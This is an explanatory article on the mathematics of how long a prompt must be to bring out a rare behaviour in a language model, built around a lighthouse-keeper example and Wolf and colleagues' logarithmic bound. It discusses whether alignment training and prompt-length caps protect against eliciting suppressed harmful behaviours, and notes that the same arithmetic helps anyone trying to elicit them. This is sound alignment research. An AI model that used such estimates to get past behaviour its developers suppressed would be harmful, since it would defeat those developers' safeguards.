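# How Long a Prompt Must Be to Bring Out an Improbable Behaviour in a Language Model

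## Why an improbable behaviour may need only a short prompt

A large language model is a program that processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For any sequence of tokens, it computes the probability of each possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text, so mathematically a language model is a probability distribution over texts. Its behaviour, including its tone, its opinions and the persona it adopts, is determined by which texts it assigns more probability.

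A prompt is the text that comes before the model's own output. It leaves the model's weights alone, these being the numbers that training has fixed. It changes the output because the model now works with conditional probabilities, the probability of a continuation given that the text began with the prompt:

P(continuation | prompt) = P(prompt followed by continuation) / P(prompt)

A prompt can greatly change a language model's behaviour. A model that hardly ever writes in the voice of a lighthouse keeper will usually do so after a few pages of a keeper's diary. According to several formal results, the necessary prompt length grows only with the logarithm of the behaviour's improbability. Each thousandfold drop in probability then adds the same number of sentences to the prompt, perhaps three, rather than making it a thousand times longer.

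### Two authors

An invented example shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose every text is written by either a newspaper columnist or a lighthouse keeper, and the columnist writes a million texts for each one by the keeper. Before we read a text, the odds that the keeper wrote it are 1 to 1,000,000. Suppose also that the keeper would be ten times as likely as the columnist to write each sentence in it, given the sentences before. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods, so each sentence multiplies the odds on the keeper by ten.

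| Sentences read | Odds, keeper to columnist | Probability of the keeper | Log-odds in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | −13.8 |
| 3 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | −6.9 |
| 5 | 1 to 10 | 9% | −2.3 |
| 6 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 7 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 2.3 |
| 8 | 100 to 1 | 99% | 4.6 |

*(Own calculation.)*

Six sentences give even odds and eight give 100 to 1. The last column shows the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, measured in nats. Multiplying odds means adding log-odds, so each tenfold increase in the odds adds 2.3 nats. The keeper starts at −13.8 nats, each sentence adds 2.3, and even odds are at zero. If the starting odds were squared, to 1 to 1,000,000,000,000, the keeper would start at −27.6 nats and reaching even odds would take twelve sentences, only twice as many (own calculation).

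The third column shows how easily short prompts could mislead a tester. Over the first three sentences, the probability rises a thousandfold but reaches only one in a thousand, so a tester who samples a few dozen outputs would record no effect. Between the fifth sentence and the seventh, it rises from 9% to 91%, which a straight line through the results for short prompts would not predict.

### Evidence per sentence

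Real sentences do not all carry the same weight. "The lamp needs oil again" points strongly to the keeper and "It rained on Tuesday" hardly at all. For a single sentence, the evidence is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under one author and its probability under the other. The average of this log-likelihood ratio, over sentences that the keeper actually writes, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

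KL(keeper ‖ columnist) = Σ P_keeper(s) · log [P_keeper(s) / P_columnist(s)]

where the sum runs over all sentences s. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two authors write exactly alike. The order matters too, since averaging over the columnist's sentences generally gives a different number.

A length worked out from the average describes typical text by the keeper, but some samples will need to be longer and some texts can be shorter. Suppose half of the keeper's sentences are a hundred times more likely from the keeper than from the other author, and the other half are equally likely from either. The KL divergence is still 2.3 nats, but six sentences from the keeper now reach even odds only about two times in three, while three sentences are enough if all of them are of the first kind (own calculation).

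Length estimates usually use a lower bound on this average, called the evidence per sentence (β). Each further sentence favours the rare author by at least β nats on average, however much text came before it. The prior (α) is the rare author's share of all texts. The two authors become equally probable after about log(1/α)/β sentences, which is called the crossover length.

An improbable behaviour needs only a short prompt if its text is also easy to tell apart from everything else the model might write, because the formula divides by the evidence each sentence carries. If the keeper and the columnist differed only in that one used semicolons slightly more often, and each sentence carried 0.01 nats, the same prior of one in a million would require about 1,380 sentences (own calculation).

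### From authors to language models

Applying this arithmetic to a language model requires the mixture assumption. Under this assumption, the model's probabilities for whole texts are a fixed weighted sum of several text distributions, called components, and a prompt reweights the components by Bayes' rule. One component shows the behaviour and has weight α before any prompt. The other components, taken together, correspond to the columnist in the earlier arithmetic. The behaviour is dominant once its component has more than half the weight.

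Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that one can always write a distribution learned from many sources as a sum over those sources, so the assumption doesn't require the network to contain separate authors. The substantive part of the assumption is that the components stay distinct enough for text to separate them, and that the model shifts its weight between them as Bayes' rule requires, which researchers have some reason to doubt.

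Researchers at AI companies describe language models in a similar way. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) say that models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, and that further training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A model that has learned many characters and mostly plays one is the sort of object the two-author example describes, though their description is not an endorsement of a formula for prompt lengths.

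### Where the idea came from

The idea of treating a prompt as evidence began as an explanation of in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey of the field, credits the first Bayesian account to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Their running example is a list of names and nationalities. Given a prompt stating that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, OpenAI's GPT-3 gives "Polish" the largest probability for Marie Curie, although nobody explicitly trained it to learn from examples.

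Xie and colleagues start from the coherence of ordinary documents. A biography stays a biography throughout, so a model that predicts the next word well must in effect identify what kind of document it is in, and the same skill identifies the task behind a list of examples. To prove that this can work, they analysed an artificial language in which a hidden "concept" generates each training document. Each concept is a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a token at each step. A prompt strings together independent examples from one concept. If the average log-likelihood ratio per example of a wrong concept against the right one settles below zero, the wrong concept's weight shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, as in the earlier example of the keeper and the columnist.

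The joins between examples add error because they are unnatural text (a biography rarely goes from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi"). The proof therefore requires the KL divergence within each example to exceed the error from the joins, and longer examples make this condition easier to meet.

Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on a synthetic dataset with five concepts and about ten million tokens. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the training data held only one concept and when the prompt used concepts absent from training, which is good evidence that it depended on the mixture of concepts in this toy setting. But with 64 examples of ten tokens each and the smallest vocabulary, a four-layer transformer (the network design behind most current language models) reached 60% accuracy, while a sixteen-layer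 one reached 85%. The theory analyses only the distribution of the training text, so it can't account for this difference.

Nor does their theorem yield a prompt length. It holds in the limit of infinitely many examples, for a model that has learned the training distribution perfectly. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, removed both restrictions. They allowed for imperfect training and for nearly any mixture of tasks, on four main conditions:

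- text on either side of a separator is roughly independent within each task;
- no token ever has a probability below some fixed floor;
- no task has a prior below some fixed floor;
- the KL divergence between the right task and any other is large enough.

They then proved that the number of examples needed is at most polynomial in the logarithm of one over the floors. That polynomial could be the square or the cube of the logarithm, so the proof shows that the number of examples needed grows slowly as the behaviour becomes rarer, but it doesn't give the exact rate.

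Their proof also explains why such a short prompt is enough. It holds even when someone randomly flips the labels in the examples, because the inputs alone are enough to identify the task. Wies and colleagues conclude that in-context learning mostly consists of recognising a task the model has already learned. Teaching a behaviour from scratch might take a very long text, but picking one of a million equally likely items takes only 13.8 nats of information, or about 20 yes-or-no answers (own calculation).

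Three of the same researchers helped apply this reasoning to behaviours instead of tasks. In April 2023 Wolf and colleagues gave what seems to be the first explicit formula for the prompt length needed to bring out a rare behaviour, in essence log(1/α) divided by β plus an allowance for how closely the model must match the component. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) published the work under the same title in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning.

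In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) restate the positive result for an ideal Bayesian predictor. If the target task had any weight in training, some long enough prompt concentrates the predictor on it. If the task had zero weight, there may be no such prompt. This is consistent with the logarithmic dependence, since log(1/α) grows without limit as α goes to zero.

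They also found a less obvious exception in networks trained on flips of coins with every possible bias. They looked for a prefix that would make the network predict as if the coin were equally likely to have a 0.2 or a 0.8 chance of heads. None of their prefixes achieved this, but retraining the weights did. More flips push the predictor towards a single coin, so a prompt can pick out one component much more easily than it can keep two equally likely. For simpler targets, some of their successful prefixes were "soft" prompts, sequences of numerical vectors that match no token, and these beat the best ordinary sequence of the same length. Estimates of prompt length in sentences do not cover soft prompts.

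Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tested the assumption of a fixed list of components more directly. In one experiment, small transformers saw sequences of balls drawn from a set of urns and had to predict the next ball. Networks trained on few urns behaved as if they kept a list of those urns and weighted each by the evidence, while networks trained on many could behave as if they simply tallied the colours and treated any urn as possible. Both strategies are Bayesian, but only the first has a separate prior for each training urn, which is the α in the length formula.

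### The practical question

Developers put much effort into making some behaviours rare. Anthropic's summary of the persona work, the *persona selection model*, describes the training after pretraining as promoting knowledgeable and helpful responses and suppressing ineffective or harmful ones. If such training makes a behaviour as rare as one text in a trillion, the developer may hope that no prompt that fits in the context window, the largest number of tokens the model accepts at once, will bring it back. Wolf and colleagues see some basis for this hope, because on their account a behaviour with a lower prior needs a longer prompt, so limiting prompt length might in theory act as a safeguard.

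How well a cap on prompt length works as a safeguard depends on β. At 2.3 nats per sentence, a cap of 100 sentences keeps a behaviour from becoming dominant only if its prior probability is below one in 10^100, which no developer could verify by sampling. At 0.01 nats per sentence, 100 sentences multiply the odds by less than three, so a one-in-a-trillion behaviour stays about as rare as it was (own calculation). The same calculation can help someone who wants to bring out a behaviour, such as a writer deciding how much of the keeper's diary to supply for the model to keep up the voice.

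Checking a claim about such a length involves these steps:

1. Establish which law the claim uses, what its proof requires, and how close to the component's behaviour it promises to bring the model.
2. Find out where the values of α and β come from, and whether anyone measured them on the model and the behaviour in question.
3. Add length for whatever pulls the other way: a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), the model's own earlier replies, or a filter that picks the best of several answers.
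4. Test whether the model weighs evidence as the proof assumes, with fixed components and no fading as the text grows.
5. Compare the predicted length with measured ones. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), for instance, reports an S-shaped curve for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, but one that follows a power of the number of examples instead of the number itself.
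6. Convert sentences into tokens, and see whether the total fits the context window and whether attention, the mechanism by which the model draws on earlier tokens, still makes use of text that long.
7. Ask which way the bound points. A proof that some prompt of twelve sentences suffices gives a developer no assurance that every prompt of five will fail.

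## The logarithmic law and its proof

Theorem 1 of Wolf and colleagues is the formal counterpart of the two-author arithmetic. It concerns a model's average behaviour, measured by a function B that gives every sentence a score between −1 and +1. In the original paper, −1 marks text that is as bad as possible in some respect, such as politeness, and +1 marks text that is as good as possible. The proof doesn't depend on −1 meaning "bad", so −1 can equally mark a sentence fully in the lighthouse keeper's voice and +1 a sentence with no trace of it. The model's behaviour after a prompt s is B_P(s), the average score of the next sentence it produces.

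### What the theorem states

Let P be the model's distribution over texts, Q the component that shows the behaviour (the keeper) and R everything else. The theorem has three conditions:

- The model is a mixture, P = α·Q + (1 − α)·R, with α above zero.
- Q is β-distinguishable from R. Take texts of n sentences drawn from Q, and for each one compute KL(Q ‖ R), the KL divergence from Q's distribution over the next sentence to R's. For every n, the average of these divergences is greater than β.
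- After every possible prompt, Q's average score is at or below some negative number γ.

Then for any tolerance ε above zero, there is a prompt after which the model's average score is below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

This is the crossover length plus a small allowance for coming within ε of the component. Tightening ε from 0.1 to 0.001 adds 4.6 nats, which is less than one sentence at β = 5 (own calculation).

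The theorem requires a mixture over whole texts. If a model instead sampled the keeper or the columnist anew for each sentence, with fixed weights, no prompt could shift those weights.

β-distinguishability is a condition on averages, and only over texts that Q itself would write. But it has to hold at every length, so R must not drift into imitating the keeper after several pages of his diary. Wolf and colleagues also treat evidence that fades as the text grows, which makes the prompt longer.

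The condition on Q's score is demanding because it must hold after every possible prompt, including prompts that Q would practically never write. The keeper has to stay in character even after a page of tax law. The proof uses the condition only at the one prompt it shows to exist, but it doesn't determine which prompt that is, so it would not be enough for the condition to hold after most prompts.

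The guarantee also covers only the next sentence. Wolf and colleagues say one could extend it to longer outputs by using paragraphs instead of sentences as the unit of text, which would change the values of α and β.

### The proof

The proof adapts the argument of Wies and colleagues and relaxes their requirement that separate stretches of text be roughly independent. It begins with Bayes' rule, which gives Q's weight after a prompt s:

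w(s) = α·Q(s) / [α·Q(s) + (1 − α)·R(s)]

The model draws its next sentence from Q with probability w(s) and from R otherwise, each conditioned on the prompt. In terms of log-odds,

log [w(s) / (1 − w(s))] = log [α / (1 − α)] + log [Q(s) / R(s)]

The prompt therefore affects the weights only through the likelihood ratio Q(s)/R(s). Even a text that the keeper would write one time in a billion is an excellent prompt if the columnist would write it only one time in 10^30.

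Next comes the behaviour score. The model's average score is w(s) times Q's average plus 1 − w(s) times R's. It differs from Q's average by 1 − w(s) times the gap between the two components, and that gap is at most 2. Since 1 − w(s) is at most (1 − α)/α times R(s)/Q(s),

|B_P(s) − B_Q(s)| ≤ 2 · [(1 − α)/α] · [R(s)/Q(s)]

Wolf and colleagues reach the same inequality by a longer route, comparing the probabilities of every possible next sentence. They then require a prompt with R(s)/Q(s) below αε/4, which makes the right-hand side smaller than ε/2. A ratio of αε/2 would be enough, so the log 4 in the theorem could be log 2 (own calculation). Their conference slides omit the constant, which is correct for scores between 0 and 1 but slightly too optimistic for scores between −1 and +1. The constant makes little difference, since log 4 comes to 0.28 of a sentence at β = 5 (own calculation).

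It remains to show that such a prompt exists. Draw k sentences from Q. The log-likelihood ratio of the whole text is the sum of the ratios for each sentence given the earlier ones, and the average of each term is one of the KL divergences in the β-distinguishability condition:

average of log [Q(s)/R(s)] = Σ average of KL(Q(· | earlier sentences) ‖ R(· | earlier sentences)) > kβ

This splitting is the standard chain rule for KL divergence, which also appears in recent work on learned predictors such as *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026). If the average over all texts exceeds kβ, at least one text has a value above kβ. Choosing k so that kβ = log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4 therefore gives a prompt with the required ratio, which completes the proof.

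Wolf and colleagues define β-distinguishability only for sentences that follow at least one earlier sentence, but the sum also includes the first sentence. Because a KL divergence is never negative, correcting for this adds at most one sentence to the required prompt length (own calculation). They also describe the prompt as growing sentence by sentence, with more than β nats per sentence at every stage, but the averaging argument proves this inequality only for the full length. If a seven-sentence prompt satisfies it, its first six sentences may not.

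### The S-shaped curve

If each sentence contributes exactly β nats and α is small, Q's weight after n sentences is

w(n) = 1 / (1 + e^(log(1/α) − βn))

This is an S-shaped logistic curve centred on the crossover length. With log(1/α) = 30 and β = 5, Q has 0.7% of the weight after five sentences, 50% after six and 99.3% after seven (own calculation).

The prior determines the prompt length at which the behaviour's probability rises, and β determines how steeply it rises. Whatever the prior, the probability goes from 10% to 90% over about 4.4/β sentences (own calculation). At β = 1 that is about 4.4 sentences. At β = 20 it is about a fifth of a sentence, so someone who measures only whole sentences will see a sudden jump.

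Wolf and colleagues prove a matching result for the case where the score is 0 or 1 and the component always scores 0. For the prompt in their theorem, the model's average score stays below 1/(1 + e^(βn − log(1/α))), which is the same curve upside down. A prompt with more than β nats per sentence brings the score down sooner. Prompts drawn at random cross over at different lengths, so a curve averaged over many of them will be flatter than the curve for any single prompt.

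### Lengths for particular values

Wolf and colleagues' experiments on two behaviours in Llama models suggested values of 18 to 30 nats for log(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. The table applies Theorem 1 to these values with a tolerance of 0.1, and adds a far rarer behaviour and a much weaker evidence rate for contrast.

| log(1/α) in nats | Prior, roughly | Sentences at β = 1 | Sentences at β = 5 | Sentences at β = 20 |
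|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1 in 66 million | 21.7 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 1 in 11 trillion | 33.7 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| 230 | 1 in 10^100 | 233.7 | 46.7 | 11.7 |

*(Own calculation. Round up to whole sentences.)*

For 30 nats and β = 5, the required prompt length is seven sentences. Going from 18 nats to 30 makes the behaviour about 160,000 times rarer but adds only 2.4 sentences at that β. An error in β matters far more than an error in α. Overestimating α by a factor of two shifts the predicted length by 0.14 of a sentence at β = 5, while overestimating β by a factor of two halves it (own calculation).

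### Prompts drawn at random

Theorem 1 proves that a suitable prompt exists, but a writer usually has particular pages of the keeper's diary and wants to know whether those will work. Wolf and colleagues answer this in Theorem 5, which concerns a prompt drawn at random from Q. The theorem needs one more condition, σ-similarity, which limits how much the evidence varies from one draw to another. The variance of the log-likelihood ratio over n sentences must stay below nσ², the total variance if the sentences were independent and each contributed σ².

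The model's average score is then below γ + ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the prompt is longer than both of these lengths:

(2/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

4σ² / (β²δ)

The log-likelihood ratio of n drawn sentences is above βn on average. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far below its average, implies that the probability of the ratio falling more than σ·√(n/δ) short of this average is below δ. Once n exceeds 4σ²/(β²δ), that shortfall is less than half of βn. The ratio is then above βn/2 with probability greater than 1 − δ, and because only half of βn is guaranteed, the other length is twice the one in Theorem 1.

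Wolf and colleagues estimated β = 20 and σ² = 50 from their measurements of one Llama model. With these values and δ = 0.1, the variance term is 5 sentences. The other term is 3.4 for 30 nats and a tolerance of 0.1, so the variance term sets the required length. A prompt drawn at random must be longer than five sentences, whereas two are enough for the prompt in Theorem 1 (own calculation).

The variance term grows quickly with the required chance of success, reaching 50 sentences for 99%. Much of this comes from a simplification in the proof, which gives up half the evidence. If the inequality is solved directly, four sentences are enough for a 90% chance and sixteen for 99% (own calculation). Even these figures may be too high for typical text, because Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution with the given variance, including very lopsided ones.

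An unlucky draw could also lower the keeper's weight, but the probability of a large drop has a limit that doesn't depend on β or σ. For text drawn from Q, the ratio of Q's prior weight to its current weight is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. The ratio starts at one and is never negative. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) gives the short proof and applies Ville's inequality, which shows that such a ratio has at most a 1/20 probability of ever reaching 20. So in at least 95% of draws from the keeper's diary, however long, the keeper's weight never falls to a twentieth of its starting value (own calculation).

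### How short a prompt could be

Theorem 1 gives a sufficient length, and Wolf and colleagues say that shorter prompts may exist. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) gives a small example in which the best prompt is shorter than the maximum allowed length and doesn't look like a typical sample from the target. An ideal predictor starts by treating every bias of a coin as equally likely. A prompt of at most ten flips must make it predict a 70% chance that the next flip is a one. The best prompt has six ones and two zeros. Although 75% of these flips are ones, the predictor in effect adds one imaginary flip of each kind to its count, which gives seven ones out of ten, or exactly 70%.

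The best prompt for predicting the next ten flips uses all ten places, with seven ones and three zeros. A longer prompt helps here because each new flip then changes the predictor's estimate less. Under this prior, the coin with a bias of exactly 0.7 has zero weight, so the formula in Theorem 1 gives no finite length, yet eight flips are enough for the predictor to assign exactly the right probability to the next one.

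There is nevertheless a limit on how short a prompt can be. Bayes' rule can also be written with the model's own probability for the prompt in the denominator:

w(s) = α · Q(s) / P(s) ≤ α / P(s)

The inequality holds because Q(s), being a probability, is at most one. In words, if the unprompted model gives a prompt probability p, that prompt can multiply the weight of a component by at most 1/p. For Q to hold more than half the weight, P(s) must be below 2α. The surprisal of the prompt, which is −log P(s), must therefore exceed

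log(1/α) − log 2

This derivation needs only the mixture assumption, with no condition on β or the behaviour. It uses the fact that a mixture gives any text at least α times the probability the component gives it. Hutter starts from the same fact in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*.

For a prior of 30 nats, the prompt needs a surprisal of at least 29.3 nats. If the model gives each token of the prompt a probability of about one in twenty, this takes ten tokens, perhaps half a sentence (own calculation). This is a weak minimum length, but the surprisal requirement rules out text that the model already expects, such as a famous quotation. Repetition is also a poor strategy, because by the tenth copy of a sentence the model can predict nearly every word, so further copies add almost no surprisal.

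If every token has a probability of at least c, the limit becomes a minimum number of tokens. Wies and colleagues also impose this condition. Each token then has a surprisal of at most log(1/c), so the prompt needs at least (log(1/α) − log 2)/log(1/c) tokens. With c equal to one in a million, 30 nats require at least three tokens (own calculation). Both this minimum and the length in Theorem 1 grow in proportion to log(1/α), so the logarithmic rate is correct under these assumptions, though the two constants may differ greatly.

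Genewein and colleagues construct a mixture in which a prompt can come close to the surprisal limit, though they call the construction artificial. Every component begins with its own code word, and no code word is the beginning of another, so prompting with one code word eliminates all the other components. That prompt's probability equals the component's prior, α, so its surprisal is log(1/α), which is log 2 above the minimum (own calculation).

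Solomonoff's universal mixture is a weighted sum that includes every computable distribution. For any computable target, some prompt makes the mixture approximate it, but that prompt may need to be very long, and closer approximations need longer prompts. Whether short prompts always exist is an open problem.

The surprisal limit has a general form in the theory of betting and statistical testing. A test martingale is a non-negative martingale that starts at one. According to Ville's theorem, as *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) presents it, a set of outcomes has probability below ε exactly when some test martingale exceeds 1/ε on all of them. For text that the model generates, w(s)/α is a test martingale, so by Ville's inequality the texts that ever raise Q's weight to one half have a combined probability of at most 2α (own calculation).

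A similar result covers text from R. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) proves that the posterior odds on one model are a martingale when the data come from the other. If the keeper's prior is one in a million, the chance that the columnist's own writing ever brings the keeper to even odds is therefore also about one in a million, however long the columnist goes on (own calculation). This result applies to text that arises by chance. Someone who selects a prompt on purpose is not sampling from the model, so the low probability of suitable texts is no obstacle to them.

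Both limits apply to Q's weight, not to the behaviour itself. A columnist can write a passable diary entry for a lighthouse keeper if an editor asks for one. If R also produces the keeper's voice after a plain request, the voice can appear with Q's weight hardly changing, and the prompt can have less surprisal than the limit requires.

### A bound that does not need β

Theorem 1 gives no length unless one knows β, or at least a lower bound for it. The inequality P(s) ≥ α·Q(s) leads to a weaker guarantee that holds without β. Dividing and taking logarithms shows that log [Q(s)/P(s)] is at most log(1/α) for every text s. Averaging over texts of N sentences drawn from Q, and applying the chain rule again, gives

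Σ average of KL(Q(· | first n sentences) ‖ P(· | first n sentences)) ≤ log(1/α), for n from 0 to N − 1

Each divergence here compares the component with the whole model P, not with R. The sum of these divergences is at most log(1/α), however long the text is. Hutter proves this inequality for any finite or countable mixture by simplifying older proofs for Solomonoff's predictor.

In the example of the keeper and the columnist, the model at first writes almost exactly like the columnist, so each sentence from the keeper adds about 2.3 nats to the total divergence. After the crossover the model writes like the keeper, and the divergence per sentence drops towards zero. The six sentences before the crossover account for nearly all of the 13.8 nats that the bound allows (own calculation).

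If N terms sum to at most log(1/α), at least one of them is no larger than log(1/α)/N. So for any target κ, some prompt of at most log(1/α)/κ sentences (rounded up) brings the divergence from component to model down to κ or less. By Pinsker's inequality, the average behaviour scores of the component and the model then differ by at most √(2κ), when scores run from −1 to +1. For example, κ = 0.005 guarantees a gap of at most 0.1, and if log(1/α) is 30 nats, a prompt of at most 30/0.005 = 6,000 sentences achieves it (own calculation).

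The corresponding published results bound how often a mixture's predictions are wrong by more than a given amount. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* notes that if a sequence's squared errors have an expected sum of c, the expected number of errors larger than ε is at most c/ε², and the probability of more than c/(ε²δ) such errors is below δ. Applying this to behaviour scores strengthens the 6,000-sentence result. In an endless text drawn from Q, the model's score differs from the component's by more than 0.1 at no more than 6,000 lengths on average, and the probability that it does so at more than 60,000 lengths is below 10% (own calculation). The result does not identify these lengths.

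A guarantee without β is possible because the two components cannot behave differently and remain hard to tell apart. Sentences from the keeper that differ clearly from the columnist's shift the weight towards the keeper. If the sentences hardly differ, the columnist already scores much like the keeper, so the weight has little effect on the score. The figure of 6,000 is for the case in between, where each sentence carries about 0.005 nats.

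For the same reason, a behaviour that is visible in every sentence provides evidence of its own. If the average scores of Q and R differ by g after each text the keeper might write, the KL divergence is at least g²/2 nats per sentence, by Pinsker's inequality. With g = 1, half the full range of the score, β can be 0.5, and the crossover for a prior of 30 nats comes after at most 60 sentences (own calculation). Estimates in the thousands therefore apply only to behaviours that barely affect the score of a typical sentence.

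Wolf and colleagues also show that, for the prompt in their theorem, the divergence from Q to the model after n sentences is less than log(1 + e^(log(1/α) − βn)). This upper bound starts near log(1/α) and falls by about β with each sentence. The average divergence must be well below it for at least part of the prompt, because the cumulative bound limits the sum of the average divergences to log(1/α). With a crossover at six sentences, the formula's values up to that point add up to at least 3.5 times that limit (own calculation). In the keeper's case, the average divergence stays near β until the crossover and then drops.

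Hutter also derives a limit on the number of wrong guesses. Suppose the component always continues a text in the same way, and the model always guesses the token to which it assigns the highest probability. The model then makes at most 2·log(1/α) mistakes over the whole text, or 60 for a prior of 30 nats. A direct count gives a slightly tighter limit of 43 (own calculation), because a wrong guess means that the correct token had a probability of at most one half, which adds at least 0.69 nats to the total. For less predictable components, Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* extends the analysis from mistakes to any bounded measure of loss.

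So far the prompt has come from Q itself, which nobody can sample directly. It could instead come from a writer imitating the keeper, or from a second model trained on keepers' diaries. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) gives the inequality for this case. For text from any source, the total divergence from that source to the mixture is at most its total divergence to the component, plus log(1/α). Suppose a writer's imitation diverges from Q by 0.01 nats per sentence. Over 6,000 sentences, its total divergence to the mixture is at most 60 + 30 = 90 nats, an average of 0.015 per sentence. Some stretch of the imitation then brings the model's average score within about 0.17 of the writer's own, compared with 0.1 for text from Q (own calculation).

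## Estimating the prior and the evidence per sentence

The crossover length depends on only two numbers, α and β, but researchers have to measure them for each model. Published figures are often for a different quantity, such as how frequently a behaviour appears in sampled outputs. Even a careful measurement means little unless researchers first define the behaviour, choose how to divide up the text and decide how close the prompted model must come to the component.

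### What to settle before measuring

A behaviour score can be a simple count. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) score over-long answers by their number of tokens, and repetitive answers by how few of their short token sequences are distinct. Other behaviours need a judge. In the main experiments of *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use a judge model that gives each answer one of five scores from 0 to 1, and count the behaviour as present at 0.75 or above. A stricter threshold makes the same behaviour rarer, so any value of α should be reported with its threshold.

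The score also determines which texts belong to the rare component. Wolf and colleagues sort the model's sources into two groups, and α is the total weight of the group that shows the behaviour. A wider group has more weight but is usually harder to tell from the rest. Suppose lighthouse keepers' diaries have a weight of one in a million and provide 2.3 nats of evidence per sentence, while all seafaring diaries together have a weight of one in 10,000 and provide 1 nat. The crossover comes after 6 sentences for the keepers' diaries and after 9.2 for the wider group, even though the wider group is a hundred times more common (own calculation).

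The unit of text matters less, as long as it is used consistently. Evidence adds up, so 0.25 nats per token is the same as 5 nats per sentence of 20 tokens, or 25 nats per paragraph of five such sentences. Offsetting a prior of 30 nats then takes 120 tokens, which is six sentences or 1.2 paragraphs (own calculation). Errors arise when someone treats a β per token as a β per sentence, or when the behaviour is visible only in stretches of text longer than the chosen unit. For example, a single sentence can't show that a diary rambles, so rambling has to be scored by paragraph. That score picks out a different component, with its own α and β.

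How strict a tolerance is depends on the scale of the score. A tolerance of 0.1 is a twentieth of the range on a scale from −1 to +1, and a tenth on a scale from 0 to 1. The requirement depends on the logarithm of the tolerance, so mixing up the two scales shifts it by 0.69 nats. That is 0.14 of a sentence at β = 5, but about seven sentences at β = 0.1 (own calculation).

### Three meanings of "the probability of the behaviour"

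People use this phrase for three quantities:

- the weight of the component that shows the behaviour, which is α;
- the frequency of the behaviour in sampled outputs, in any wording and from whichever component;
- the probability of one exact text that shows the behaviour.

The length formula should use only the component's weight. Suppose a model assigns one particular diary entry a log-probability of −200 nats, which is ordinary for an 80-token text. Suppose it also writes in the keeper's voice, in any wording, once in 1,000 samples, and that nine out of ten of those samples are the columnist imitating a keeper.

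| Quantity | Value | Nats | Crossover length at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact wording | about 1 in 10^87 | 200 | 40 sentences |
| The voice in any wording | 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 1.4 sentences |
| The keeper's component | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 1.8 sentences |

*(Own calculation.)*

The estimate of 40 sentences is an artefact of counting only one of an astronomical number of possible wordings. If every wording were as improbable as this one, it would take about 10^84 of them to reach a combined frequency of one in 1,000 (own calculation).

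In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that the probability of an exact text can be computed in a single pass through the model but leaves out every rewording. They also use the probability of a telling keyword given the words before it. This takes equally little compute and is usually larger, but it assumes that the earlier words are already in place. The share of repeated samples that show the behaviour is closest to the quantity of interest, but it takes the most compute to estimate.

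An exact text is more useful if we also know its probability under the component. Suppose a diary entry has a log-probability of −200 nats under the model and −170 nats under the component. Since P(s) is at least α·Q(s), log(1/α) must be at least 30 nats (own calculation).

Frequency and weight are related by a simple average. If the component shows the behaviour in a share f_Q of its outputs and everything else shows it in a share f_R, the model's overall frequency is

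f = α·f_Q + (1 − α)·f_R

Since f_R can't be negative, α is at most f/f_Q. A measured frequency therefore gives an upper limit on the prior, and a prompt length calculated from that limit may be too short. In the table, ignoring the columnist's impressions puts the crossover about half a sentence too early.

We can make α exactly equal to f by defining Q as the model's own output restricted to texts that show the behaviour, and R as the rest of its output. However, β may then be tiny for most of the text. For example, if the behaviour is a confession on the last page of a diary, the earlier pages may look like anyone's diary, and text from this Q provides hardly any evidence until the end.

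A frequency also depends on the text that comes before the answer. Chat models normally receive a question before they write, so the share of answers in the keeper's voice reflects the component's weight after the question, and one should count further sentences from that point. The question's wording can change this weight a great deal. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewordings shifted the rates they measured by several orders of magnitude. A shift of two orders of magnitude is 4.6 nats, equivalent to the evidence from about one sentence at β = 5 or nearly five at β = 1 (own calculation).

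### Measuring how often a rare output occurs

Plain sampling is impractical for very rare behaviours. If n samples contain no instance of the behaviour, we can be 95% confident only that its frequency f is below about 3/n. If 10,000 samples contain none, log(1/f) is at least 8.1 nats at that confidence. Showing that it is at least 18 nats would take about 200 million samples, and 30 nats about 32 trillion (own calculation).

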